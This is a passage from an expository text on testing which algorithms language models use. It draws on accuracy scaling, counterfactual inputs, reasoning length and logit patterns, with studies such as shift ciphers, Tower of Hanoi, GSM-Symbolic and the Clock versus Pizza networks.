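The written steps show more than the final answers. Each row of the table gives percentages for GPT-4 on 100 strings, calculated from the counts that Prabhakar and colleagues report for two shifts.

| Strings | Shift | All written letters right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 4 | 26 | 53 |
| Most likely | 13 | 16 | 70 |
| Least likely | 4 | 21 | 8 |
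| Least likely | 13 | 16 | 26 |

GPT-4's final answers often differ from the letters it wrote in the preceding steps. If the steps give S, T, A, Z, for example, it may still answer "stay". This raises accuracy on likely words and lowers it on unlikely ones, as probabilistic reasoning predicts. At shift 13, however, the final answers are more accurate than the written letters even for unlikely strings. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at this shift GPT-4 can also decode the word directly, without using the written steps.

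Memorisation seems to improve the written letters too. GPT-4 wrote all the letters correctly 26% of the time at shift 4 and 16% of the time at shift 13. If it counted with a constant slip rate, its accuracy at shift 13 would be only about 1%, because the number of steps rises from 28 to 91. Either it remembers some letter pairs for shift 13, or its slip rate changes as the number of steps grows. The table of 650 entries would account for the 16% without any counting.

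Reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, do better but still showed some of the same influences in 2024. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It decoded shifts 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was likely, but did better at 13 when the answer was less likely. Much stronger models released since then may make too few errors on seven-letter words for this test to be useful. Longer messages would restore the errors, but would also change the number of steps.

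### Permutation tracking

In the cipher study, the candidate algorithms predict different accuracies. Making problems harder can also separate candidates if one part of the answer stays accurate on larger problems than another part does.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track the order of a row of objects through a series of rearrangements. If the objects start as ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. The model receives up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and has to give the order after each one. Many other problems that involve tracking a changing situation, such as evaluating true-or-false expressions, reduce to the five-object version.

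The obvious candidate algorithm applies the rearrangements one at a time. If each layer of the network can apply one, a sequence of 100 needs about 100 layers, but Pythia-160M, the model used in most of the experiments, has only 12. The associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on, which is possible because the grouping does not affect the result. Each layer doubles the group size, so seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements.

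Any rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, a property called its parity. The parity-associative algorithm first finds the parity of the final order by counting the odd rearrangements and checking whether the total is odd, which takes a small number of layers at any length. This eliminates half of the possible orders, leaving three of the six for three objects. The network then finds the right order among those left by combining groups of rearrangements, as in the associative algorithm.

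These two candidates would fail differently on long sequences. In the parity-associative algorithm, the grouping can break down while the parity count still works. A model would then guess among the three orders with the right parity, which gives 33% accuracy on the order and 100% on its parity. The associative algorithm doesn't track parity separately, so a model that loses track of the order loses track of its parity too, and accuracy falls towards 17% on the order and 50% on its parity.

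Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy on parity and accuracy on the full order each dropped below 98%. In some models, parity accuracy dropped at a longer length than order accuracy, and in others both dropped at the same length. A very small gap would not be evidence for a separate parity count, because random errors can produce one. With three objects, two of the five wrong orders have the right parity, so when random errors bring order accuracy down to 97%, parity is still right 98.2% of the time. Both accuracies fell steeply, so this effect could produce only a small gap in length.

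Two equal cutoffs are weaker evidence than two different ones, because any algorithm that computes the order as a whole would produce equal cutoffs, including one that applies the rearrangements one at a time. Li and colleagues needed internal analysis to narrow this down, so they used probes and a form of interchange intervention. They found patterns that match the associative algorithm in the models with equal cutoffs and the parity-associative algorithm in the others. Probes and interventions always gave the same classification for a given model.

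The output test is much cheaper, and it works early. Models of the parity-associative type first learned the parity over the full 100 rearrangements and only later learned the order, while the other type learned both together. Li and colleagues therefore classified later models by their outputs after 10,000 training steps, about 7% of the way through their standard training. This allowed them to compare many training runs:

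- GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two types, with or without earlier training on text.
- Pythia models tended towards the associative type if they had earlier training on text and the parity-associative type if they had not.
- Models that first learned to predict parity alone went on to become the parity-associative type.
- The size of the model made little difference.

As with the hundred BERT runs, the order of the training data alone could change the result.

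Li and colleagues warn that their signatures are "necessary, but not sufficient" for the corresponding algorithm, so a model that shows one may be doing something more complicated. The description of the parity-associative algorithm is also still incomplete, because it doesn't specify how the network combines the information that remains after parity. Li and colleagues found that different runs seem to represent it differently, and suspect that this part of the algorithm relies on heuristics or memorisation.

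### Does a collapse show a missing ability?

Researchers have sometimes taken a steep fall in accuracy as evidence that models lack an ability altogether. In *Faith and Fate*, for example, Nouha Dziri and colleagues (2023) studied multiplication and other problems that require many small operations, and suggested that transformers lack the expressive power to compute functions composed of simpler ones.

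*A model of errors in transformers* proposes accumulating noise as a rival explanation. In its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 multiplied 7,869 by numbers of increasing length. They also attempted another problem from Dziri and colleagues, which is to find the largest sum of numbers from a list without choosing two neighbours. The prompt for that problem included a detailed procedure, so the models didn't have to devise one. Accuracy followed the noise curve on both problems.

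This means that a missing ability is not needed to explain these models' results. It is weaker evidence about the models of 2023, because written reasoning lets a transformer compute functions that it cannot compute in a single pass. A good fit to a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters is also not very specific evidence for noise in attention.

A similar dispute followed *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but its accuracy was nearly zero from about eight disks on. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not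 developed general problem-solving abilities.

Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that long solutions run into output limits. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. Lawsen accepted that the collapse comes well before 12 disks, but argued that models cut their answers short, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid excessive length. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded in a small number of trials. But programs for this puzzle are common, and writing one does not test whether a model can carry out the moves.

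The evidence mostly counts against output limits as the main cause. Shojaee and colleagues report that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023, and a model that only stopped early would not have made a wrong move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports no truncated answers with a limit of 30,000 tokens. When Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), it still began to fail at around eight disks.

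None of this rules out slips, because the model must still get every move right when it solves the puzzle in stages. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a gradual fall in accuracy as moves increase looks like a sudden drop when plotted against the number of disks. The next table gives illustrative predictions in per cent, with the noise set to give 50% at seven disks.

| Disks | Moves | 0.1% slip per move | 1% slip per move | Accumulating noise |
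|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97 | 73 | 100 |
| 7 | 127 | 88 | 28 | 50 |
| 8 | 255 | 77 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36 | 0 | 1 |

Accumulating noise can produce near-perfect accuracy at five disks and near-zero accuracy soon after eight, but a constant slip rate cannot. In response to the suggestion that random sampling causes the errors, Shojaee and colleagues show that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also collapsed at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. But this setting removes only the randomness in choosing tokens. In the cipher study, temperature zero raised GPT-4's accuracy at shift 13 from 0.33% to 30%, but most of the errors remained.

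*A model of errors in transformers* varied the number of moves while keeping the number of disks at ten. It labelled the disks in random order to prevent recall of known solutions, and asked for only the first c moves. The prompt told the model to choose each disk by writing the move number in binary and finding the last 1. For example, move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the model should move the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, following the noise curve.

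Shojaee and colleagues observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. This fits neither slips nor noise that depends only on the number of moves so far, since under both the first error should come at about the same point for either size. With only 25 samples per size, chance could account for part of the difference. The model might also use different procedures for different sizes, as Gemini Pro seems to do when adding numbers. Varying the number of disks while asking for the same number of moves would help to decide between these explanations.

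### Supplied algorithms and impossible puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same difficulty. They consider this surprising because following a procedure should take less work than finding one. Sinha and colleagues interpret the result as the models already knowing the procedure but failing to carry it out, which would make it less surprising. Both groups accept that the models fail at execution, but they disagree about whether that counts as a failure of reasoning.

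To show that the result was not specific to the Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers have to swap sides. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a trial-and-error search that backs up whenever it gets stuck. Following it takes at least as much work as solving the puzzle directly, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence about how well the models can execute a given algorithm.

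In River Crossing, the third puzzle in the dispute, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had received zero on unsolvable problems. Shojaee and colleagues then restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They note that most models already failed at three pairs, a problem that takes only 11 crossings.

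Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the puzzle, with ten trials each. It reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. With a boat for four, two pairs can repeatedly cross and one can return, which moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings without separating an actor from their agent. With a boat for three, the pairs have to split up, and few sequences are safe. A procedure that finds a repeating pattern can solve the puzzle for 100 pairs almost as easily as for ten. If a procedure searches for a solution instead, the difficulty depends more on the number of safe choices than on the length of the solution.

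A sudden drop in accuracy can be hard to recognise if the tested sizes are far apart. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that models fell from 80–90% on 4×4 Sudoku to below 10% on 9×9, and calls this a sudden collapse, unlike the gradual decline on arithmetic and sorting. But two sizes are too few to show whether a decline is gradual or sudden. If the chance of error were the same for every cell, 85% accuracy on 16 cells would become 44% on 81 cells, so accuracy did fall faster than the number of cells suggests. However, the amount of searching probably also grows faster than the number of cells.

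### Reasoning length as response time

The length of written reasoning is the nearest equivalent of a response time, and it can distinguish other algorithms besides digit-by-digit procedures and lookups. A search, for example, may need many times more tokens for each added element.

Token counts can distinguish candidate algorithms even when accuracy does not. In the main cipher test by McCoy and colleagues, o1-preview was about equally accurate at shifts 12 and 13, but used far more tokens for shift 12. Counting backward takes 12 steps per letter for shift 12 and 13 for shift 13, while counting forward takes 14 and 13, so neither direction should produce a large difference in tokens. The result rules out a candidate whose reasoning length depends only on the number of letters to count, and favours one in which the more common shift, 13, has some advantage. OpenAI reported the number of tokens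 but hid their content, so McCoy and colleagues could not check what the model did with them.

The puzzles gave a less clear result. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning grew longer with puzzle size, then became shorter near the point of collapse, although the models had plenty of tokens left. They see this as a limit on how models scale their effort. But a failed run can also be short because the error came early. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues raise this problem for their own experiment, where the total token count depends on when the model fails, so they also report the average per request. This average also fell once the puzzle was too hard. But when two copies of the model worked on it together, they kept writing at length and often got stuck in loops without making an illegal move. Experimenters who want to infer the number of steps from length should start with correct answers,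 because these at least come from a completed procedure.

Other researchers directly compare the length of models' reasoning with human response times. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda et al., 2025) argues that models write more on problems that take people longer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) extends the comparison to content moderation dilemmas and stresses that neither study aims to show that people and models reach decisions by similar internal processes. Two different algorithms can both take longer on harder problems, just as two systems can make similar errors because some inputs are hard for almost any system.

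Question length could also cause such a correlation. People take longer to read a long question, and models may write more in response to one. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which concerns inference to the best explanation, the correlation between question length and human response time was 0.67. The researchers therefore removed the part of both response time and token count that question length could predict. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the remaining correlation was highly significant, so reading time does not explain all of the agreement.

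Even then, tokens are an imprecise unit of work. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls the token count "a coarse proxy for computational cost" and suggests measuring how many layers the network needs to settle on each token. Repetition can also inflate the count. Shojaee and colleagues show an example in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet immediately found the correct three moves for the two-disk Tower of Hanoi, then went over them at least six more times. Its token count would suggest a procedure with many more steps than the puzzle needs.

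## Changing the input in ways that should or should not matter

Difficulty scaling compares problems that take different amounts of work. An experimenter can also keep the work roughly the same and change something else, such as the names in a word problem. This produces a counterfactual input, which differs from the original in one chosen respect, while the network stays the same.

Counterfactual inputs allow two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something a candidate algorithm does not use, so the candidate predicts the same answer as before. A sensitivity test changes something the candidate does use, so the candidate predicts a particular new answer.

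Take this problem: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Here are three candidates for how a network might get there:

- **Meaning:** work out which quantities count towards the total, then calculate.
- **Every number:** turn each number into an operation according to the words near it, so that "twice" means multiply and "smaller" or "gave away" means subtract.
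- **Stored answer:** return the answer to the stored problem that shares the most words with this one.

| Change to the problem | Meaning | Every number | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Oliver becomes Amara | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| 44 becomes 45 | 193 | 193 | 190 |
| Add: five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average | 190 | 185 | 190 |
| Add: he gave away five of Sunday's kiwis | 185 | 185 | 190 |

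The new name does not distinguish between these candidates. The two added clauses are most useful together, because a network that ignored every added clause would pass the invariance test in the fourth row but fail the sensitivity test in the fifth.

### Altered rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed a rule of the task. One of their 11 tasks was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine. For 27 + 45, the units add to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the answer is 73. A procedure that takes the base as a setting gives 73, one that always uses base ten gives 72, and one that uses the right base but loses the carry gives 63. Sums such as 12 + 13 can't distinguish these procedures, because all three give 25.

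A model might fail such a task only because it did not understand the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler question to each task to check comprehension. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one (20 follows 18). The table shows GPT-4's percentage scores on five of the tasks when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule | Check |
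|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 in place of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | List positions start at 1 in place of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Legality of chess openings | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Numbers on the cards must be mixed | 100 | 61 | 96 |

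If GPT-4 had misunderstood base 9 on 10% of the problems and otherwise added as well as it did in base 10, it would have scored at least 88%. Misunderstanding on that scale cannot explain its score of 38.6%, although the model may have lost track of the rule more often while it was also adding. The check matters more for weaker models. The 2023 version of Claude scored 0.9% in base 9 but passed only 47.5% of the checks, so its failure is weak evidence of how it adds. The chess score is also hard to interpret, because half the openings were legal, so guessing would give 50%.

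GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 (60.2% and 74.0%) than in bases 9 and 11 (38.6% and 56.5%), although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so this suggests that practice with a particular base matters. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9, and it scored 99.9% in base 10. The lower base 9 score therefore shows that GPT-4 often failed to add in that base from the instruction alone, not that it was unable to.

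The results exclude a procedure that works equally well in every base, but not every general procedure. GPT-4 could have converted the numbers to base 10, added them and converted the result back, much as one of Block's multiplying machines goes through binary. This method works in any base, but the conversions add steps where the model can make mistakes. Wu and colleagues raise the same problem for their music task, where a model may first recall a melody in its usual key and then transpose it.

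These models date from 2023, so their scores may not hold for current models. More recent studies have found related failures using different tests. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gives examples of fine-tuned models that ignored an altered rule in the question and used the one they had memorised. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were still far from perfect at working out the consequences of "what if" premises. But those questions are open-ended, so a candidate algorithm does not predict a single answer to them as it does for 27 + 45.

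### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They generated 50 variants from each template and tested 25 models. Changing the names should make no difference, and changing the numbers should change the correct answer but not a model's chance of getting it right, as long as the arithmetic is no harder.

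Most models scored higher on the original questions than on the variants. Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, for example, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

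In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected that each original score comes from only 100 questions. A model that gets 87 of them right could have a true accuracy between 79% and 92%, so chance alone might explain Gemma2-9B's decline. When they tested each model separately, three did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. When they analysed several models together, they found weak evidence of an overall decline.

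The arithmetic may also have become harder. One original question involves 62 toys, but its template draws that number from between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimate that the larger numbers in this template reduce Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all three calculations correctly from 86.6% to 82.1%, a drop of 4.5 points. The model's overall decline was 5.9 points. Harder arithmetic would explain less of the decline in Gemma2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in its answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about two points, but the model's score fell by eight.

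In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the open models. They compared each question with its own variants so that differences in difficulty between questions would not obscure the result. Eight models' scores changed significantly. However, the variants contained larger numbers overall, and after the researchers adjusted for this, about half of the eight changes were no longer significant.

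They also tried other prompts on all eight models to find out where each one went wrong. Phi-2's decline disappeared when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer, which points to arithmetic errors. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the prompt had it list the given quantities first, which suggests that it had been losing track of which number belonged to what. These explanations are tentative, because a decline can stop being statistically significant without becoming much smaller. Długosz and colleagues present them as hypotheses to be checked by internal analysis. The results do show that the same drop in accuracy can have different causes in different models.

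In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that a model that understood a question would get every renamed version right, and that one that did not would get every version wrong. Gemma2-9B got some versions right and others wrong. This argument in effect assumes a lapse rate of zero, so it rules out only a procedure that never lapses.

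### Clauses that change nothing

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops when they added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one of their examples, the remark about small kiwis, both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, as the "every number" candidate would. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on variants without such a clause to 63.1% on those with one, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse with the added clauses than on the original questions.

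This counts against the "meaning" candidate only if the clause really is irrelevant. A reader might reasonably take the remark about small kiwis as a hint to leave them out, since there would otherwise be no reason to mention them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. The models' accuracy fell by nearly as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant, such as a remark that four of the boys in a group have sisters in it. On those 117 problems, accuracy fell by at most two points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

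With 117 problems, the test could miss a drop in accuracy of a few points, but not one of 30. A more serious concern is that GPT-5.5 may recognise a clause as irrelevant exactly when other models would also ignore it. The sorting would then remove the clauses that mislead models, including any that would not mislead a careful person. A second model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and accuracy did not fall measurably on those either, but human judges would be a better check.

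Ambiguity does not explain every error in the original study. One question clearly asks what Liam should pay for school supplies now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview took 10% off the current prices.

A clause also makes the problem longer and adds a number to it, either of which could lower accuracy. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these effects with filler clauses:

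- Filler without any digits had no measurable effect, so extra length alone does not explain the drop.
- Filler that contained the same number in a purely descriptive role lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points.
- Clauses like the one about small kiwis lowered it by about 10 points.

So at least about half of the drop comes from the mere presence of another number, and the rest depends on what the clause appears to mean.

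### Likely answers and common tasks

An experimenter can also work out from how a network was trained which features are likely to affect its output when they shouldn't. Language models are trained to predict internet text, so McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected in *Embers of Autoregression* that the models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and when the task is common, even if neither should matter.

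GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. Copying the words from last to first works the same way whether or not the result makes sense, so the scores rule out that procedure with a constant error rate. As in the letter-counting example, GPT-4 could still follow the procedure but drift towards likely text as it writes. This seems to have happened in another task, which was to swap every "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. The correct answer began "It few with it", but GPT-4 wrote "It flew with a few kinds", which is closer to ordinary English.

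The same study tested whether GPT-4 does better on common tasks than on rarer ones of similar complexity. GPT-4 gave the correct answer for 328 when asked to multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It also translated sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, with 42% accuracy, compared with 23% for a rarer form. A procedure that follows the stated steps would not be more accurate on the familiar version.

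A year later, McCoy and colleagues found much smaller differences in o1-preview, the reasoning model whose shift-cipher accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, so that version was harder for it. It also sorted words about as well in reverse alphabetical order as in alphabetical order, but when all the words began with "i", it did substantially better in alphabetical order. Passing an invariance test with a score near 100% is therefore weak evidence that a model is indifferent to the change, because the problems may be too easy to reveal a difference.

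### What a drop excludes

A drop in accuracy larger than sampling error rules out a procedure that ignores the changed feature and makes errors equally often whatever that feature is. The network could still be using a procedure that ignores the feature but makes errors more often for some values of it.

The network might follow the same procedure but read the altered input less accurately. For example, an unfamiliar name may take up several tokens, and a long number is easier to miscopy than a short one. The filler clauses test for this kind of problem because they add the same length and an extra number without the misleading meaning.

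A network may also combine memorisation with a general procedure. Suppose it has memorised the answers to 40% of the original questions and its general procedure solves 80% of any questions it has not memorised. It will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 88% on the originals and 80% on variants with new numbers. A drop of only eight points can therefore occur even when the network has memorised many of the answers. The drop also does not rule out a general procedure, since this network has one that solves most of the questions.

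The wrong answers can help distinguish these explanations. If the model is recalling memorised answers, some of its errors on the variants will be the answers to the original questions, such as 190 after 44 is changed to 45. Misreading the numbers would seldom lead it to exactly that answer.

### The comparison with people

People also make more mistakes on unfamiliar problems, so some critics of these tests would not draw conclusions from a model's drop in performance. Ivanova and colleagues point out that people miscopy numbers and make arithmetic errors too. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse under an altered rule if they have little time, but hypothesise that they would manage with enough time to think and revise. They did not test people on their tasks.

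Some evidence suggests that the same questions are hard for people and models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with 42 open models on everyday reasoning questions. People were right more often on questions where a model's logits favoured the correct answer by a wider margin. Each additional standard deviation of that margin corresponded to an increase of about five percentage points in human accuracy, and accounting for word frequency hardly changed the figure.

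The objection that people show similar drops is a good argument against the claim that a drop proves a model cannot reason, because the same standard would show that people cannot reason either. But a candidate algorithm can still be ruled out. If it predicts equal accuracy on two versions of a problem and the network's accuracy differs, the prediction is wrong regardless of how people perform. A similar drop in people would also count against the algorithm as an account of how they solve the problem.

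Human scores still help check the test, as they did for HANS. If careful people also subtract the small kiwis, the clause is probably ambiguous and the "meaning" candidate should not predict 190. If they reliably answer 190, ambiguity becomes a much less plausible explanation.

### High accuracy from memorised associations

The tests so far start from a drop in accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy: Introducing a Symbolic-Mechanistic Approach to Interpretable Evaluation* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) shows that a network can also score well on new data without using the intended algorithm. The network's task is to turn an English request into a query in SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. The request uses synonyms for the table and column names, which the network should look up in a schema, a description of the database. For example, "Pull up url from safekeeping copy"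 refers to the column "website" in the table "backup".

The researchers trained two copies of a small language model, one with the schema in every example and one without it. They then tested both on unseen requests, with these results in per cent:

| Schema in training | Schema in test | Correct names | Whole query correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 93.5 | 72.1 |
| No | Yes | 83.6 | 10.4 |
| Yes | No | 40.4 | 0.0 |
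| Yes | Yes | 99.1 | 94.0 |

The model in the first row produced nearly 94% of the names correctly without ever seeing a schema. It must have learned which database names usually go with which English words, and the test requests, though new, evidently used many of the same pairs.

A sensitivity test can show whether the network reads the schema or relies on a stored association. An experimenter gives it the same request with two schemas, one that calls the column "website" and one that calls it "link". A procedure that reads the schema gives two different answers, while a stored association gives the same answer both times and is wrong at least once. Adding the schema to the test, as in the second row, gives a result that is harder to interpret. The model had never seen a schema in its prompt, so the unfamiliar format may have disrupted its output, whatever the schema contained.

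Habibi and colleagues ran a test similar to the two-schema test on 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one schema word. They measured how much the change shifted the difference in logits between the correct name and an alternative. The average shift was 1.88 for the model trained with schemas and 0.65 for a model that had never learned to use them. Because the second model's logits also shifted, a shift alone does not show that a network looks names up.

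Habibi and colleagues also replaced activations to see whether the effect passed through the same layer each time. The model trained with schemas passed this internal test on 76% of the pairs and the other model on 59%. They argue that the internal test separates the models better than accuracy does, because its gap is 17 points, while the gap in correct names is about 6. But the share of wholly correct queries, 94.0% against 72.1%, separates them by 22 points. The results are good evidence that a high score can hide memorised associations, but they are not good evidence that finding those associations requires looking inside the network.

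## Comparing candidates by probabilities and numerical predictions

Two networks that always answer correctly can still assign different probabilities to the right answer. For example, both might correctly give 12 as the remainder when 47 + 24 is divided by 59, but one might give 12 a probability of 99% and the other 51%. Accuracy doesn't measure this difference. A candidate algorithm that specifies a logit for every possible answer also predicts the probability the network should give each one, so the two networks may support different candidates.

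A network's overall confidence is weak evidence about which algorithm it uses, because further training can raise confidence without changing the algorithm. How confidence varies across inputs is more informative.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a clock face, where that number is 12, three hours after 10 is 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59, a task with 3,481 possible input pairs. The networks reached perfect accuracy, so there were no errors to compare. The two main candidate algorithms both place the numbers on a circle.

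The Clock algorithm adds angles:

1. Place a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that the network settles on in training.
2. Add the angles by multiplying coordinates. For example, cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) equals cos(w(a + b)).
3. Compare the resulting point with the point for each possible answer c. The logit for c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.

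The Pizza algorithm averages points:

1. Place a and b on the circle in the same way.
2. Find the midpoint between them. Its angle is w(a + b)/2 or exactly opposite, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.
3. Double the angle, which gives w(a + b) in either case. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
4. Compare the result with each possible answer. The logit for c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

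All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the answers divide the disc into slices. If a and b are nearly opposite, their midpoint falls close to the centre, where the slices meet.

The next table shows the results of both formulas for three pairs whose sum is 11 modulo 59, with k = 1. The margin is the difference between the correct answer's logit and the highest logit among the wrong answers.

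| Pair | Distance round the circle | Pizza factor | Clock margin | Pizza margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.00567 | 0.00566 |
| 13 and 57 | 15 | 0.698 | 0.00567 | 0.00395 |
| 20 and 50 | 29 | 0.027 | 0.00567 | 0.00015 |

The extra factor in the Pizza formula does not depend on c, so it shrinks all the logits for a pair in the same proportion. The top answer stays the same, but its margin over the other answers becomes very small.

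Trained networks use several circles, and numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues describe in most detail used three circles, with k equal to 17, 3 and 44. If the circles are weighted equally, the correct logit is 3 when the two numbers are equal and 0.91 when they are 29 apart. The signature is therefore weaker than on a single circle, but still visible.

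Zhong and colleagues also edited this network so that it could use only one circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula suggests it should if there is any noise. With all three circles it reached 91.4%. A Clock network restricted to one circle stayed at 100%. This test supports the distinction between the two algorithms, but it requires changing the network as well as observing its outputs.

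### Distance irrelevance

To classify networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. Their measure, distance irrelevance, takes three steps:

1. For each value of a − b, find the standard deviation of the correct logit over all pairs with that difference.
2. Average these standard deviations.
3. Divide by the standard deviation over all pairs.

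A result of 0 means that a − b completely determines the correct logit, and a result near 1 means that a − b has almost no influence on it. A transformer with attention fixed to weigh both inputs equally scored 0.17, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. Zhong and colleagues classify the first as a Pizza network and the second as a Clock network. If the correct logits have a similar spread at every value of a − b, then a − b accounts for about 97% of their variance in the Pizza network and 28% in the Clock network.

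The low score is good evidence against an exact Clock, but the high score is weaker evidence for one. The exact Clock formula gives the same correct logit for every pair, so both standard deviations are zero and the measure is undefined. The score of 0.85 therefore reflects variation that the formula leaves out. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Clock network to single circles, they unexpectedly found that its correct logits varied with a + b. They suggest that the final comparison step is imperfect.

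A good fit to one formula is also not enough without the fit to the other for comparison. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in all of the Pizza network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%. The 75% is not partial support for the Clock, because the two formulas share a factor, and the Clock formula would still explain about 80% of the variance in a network that followed the Pizza formula exactly.

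Distance irrelevance also requires the raw logits, because adding the same amount to every logit for one pair changes the correct logit but not the probabilities. Someone who can see only probabilities can use margins instead, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

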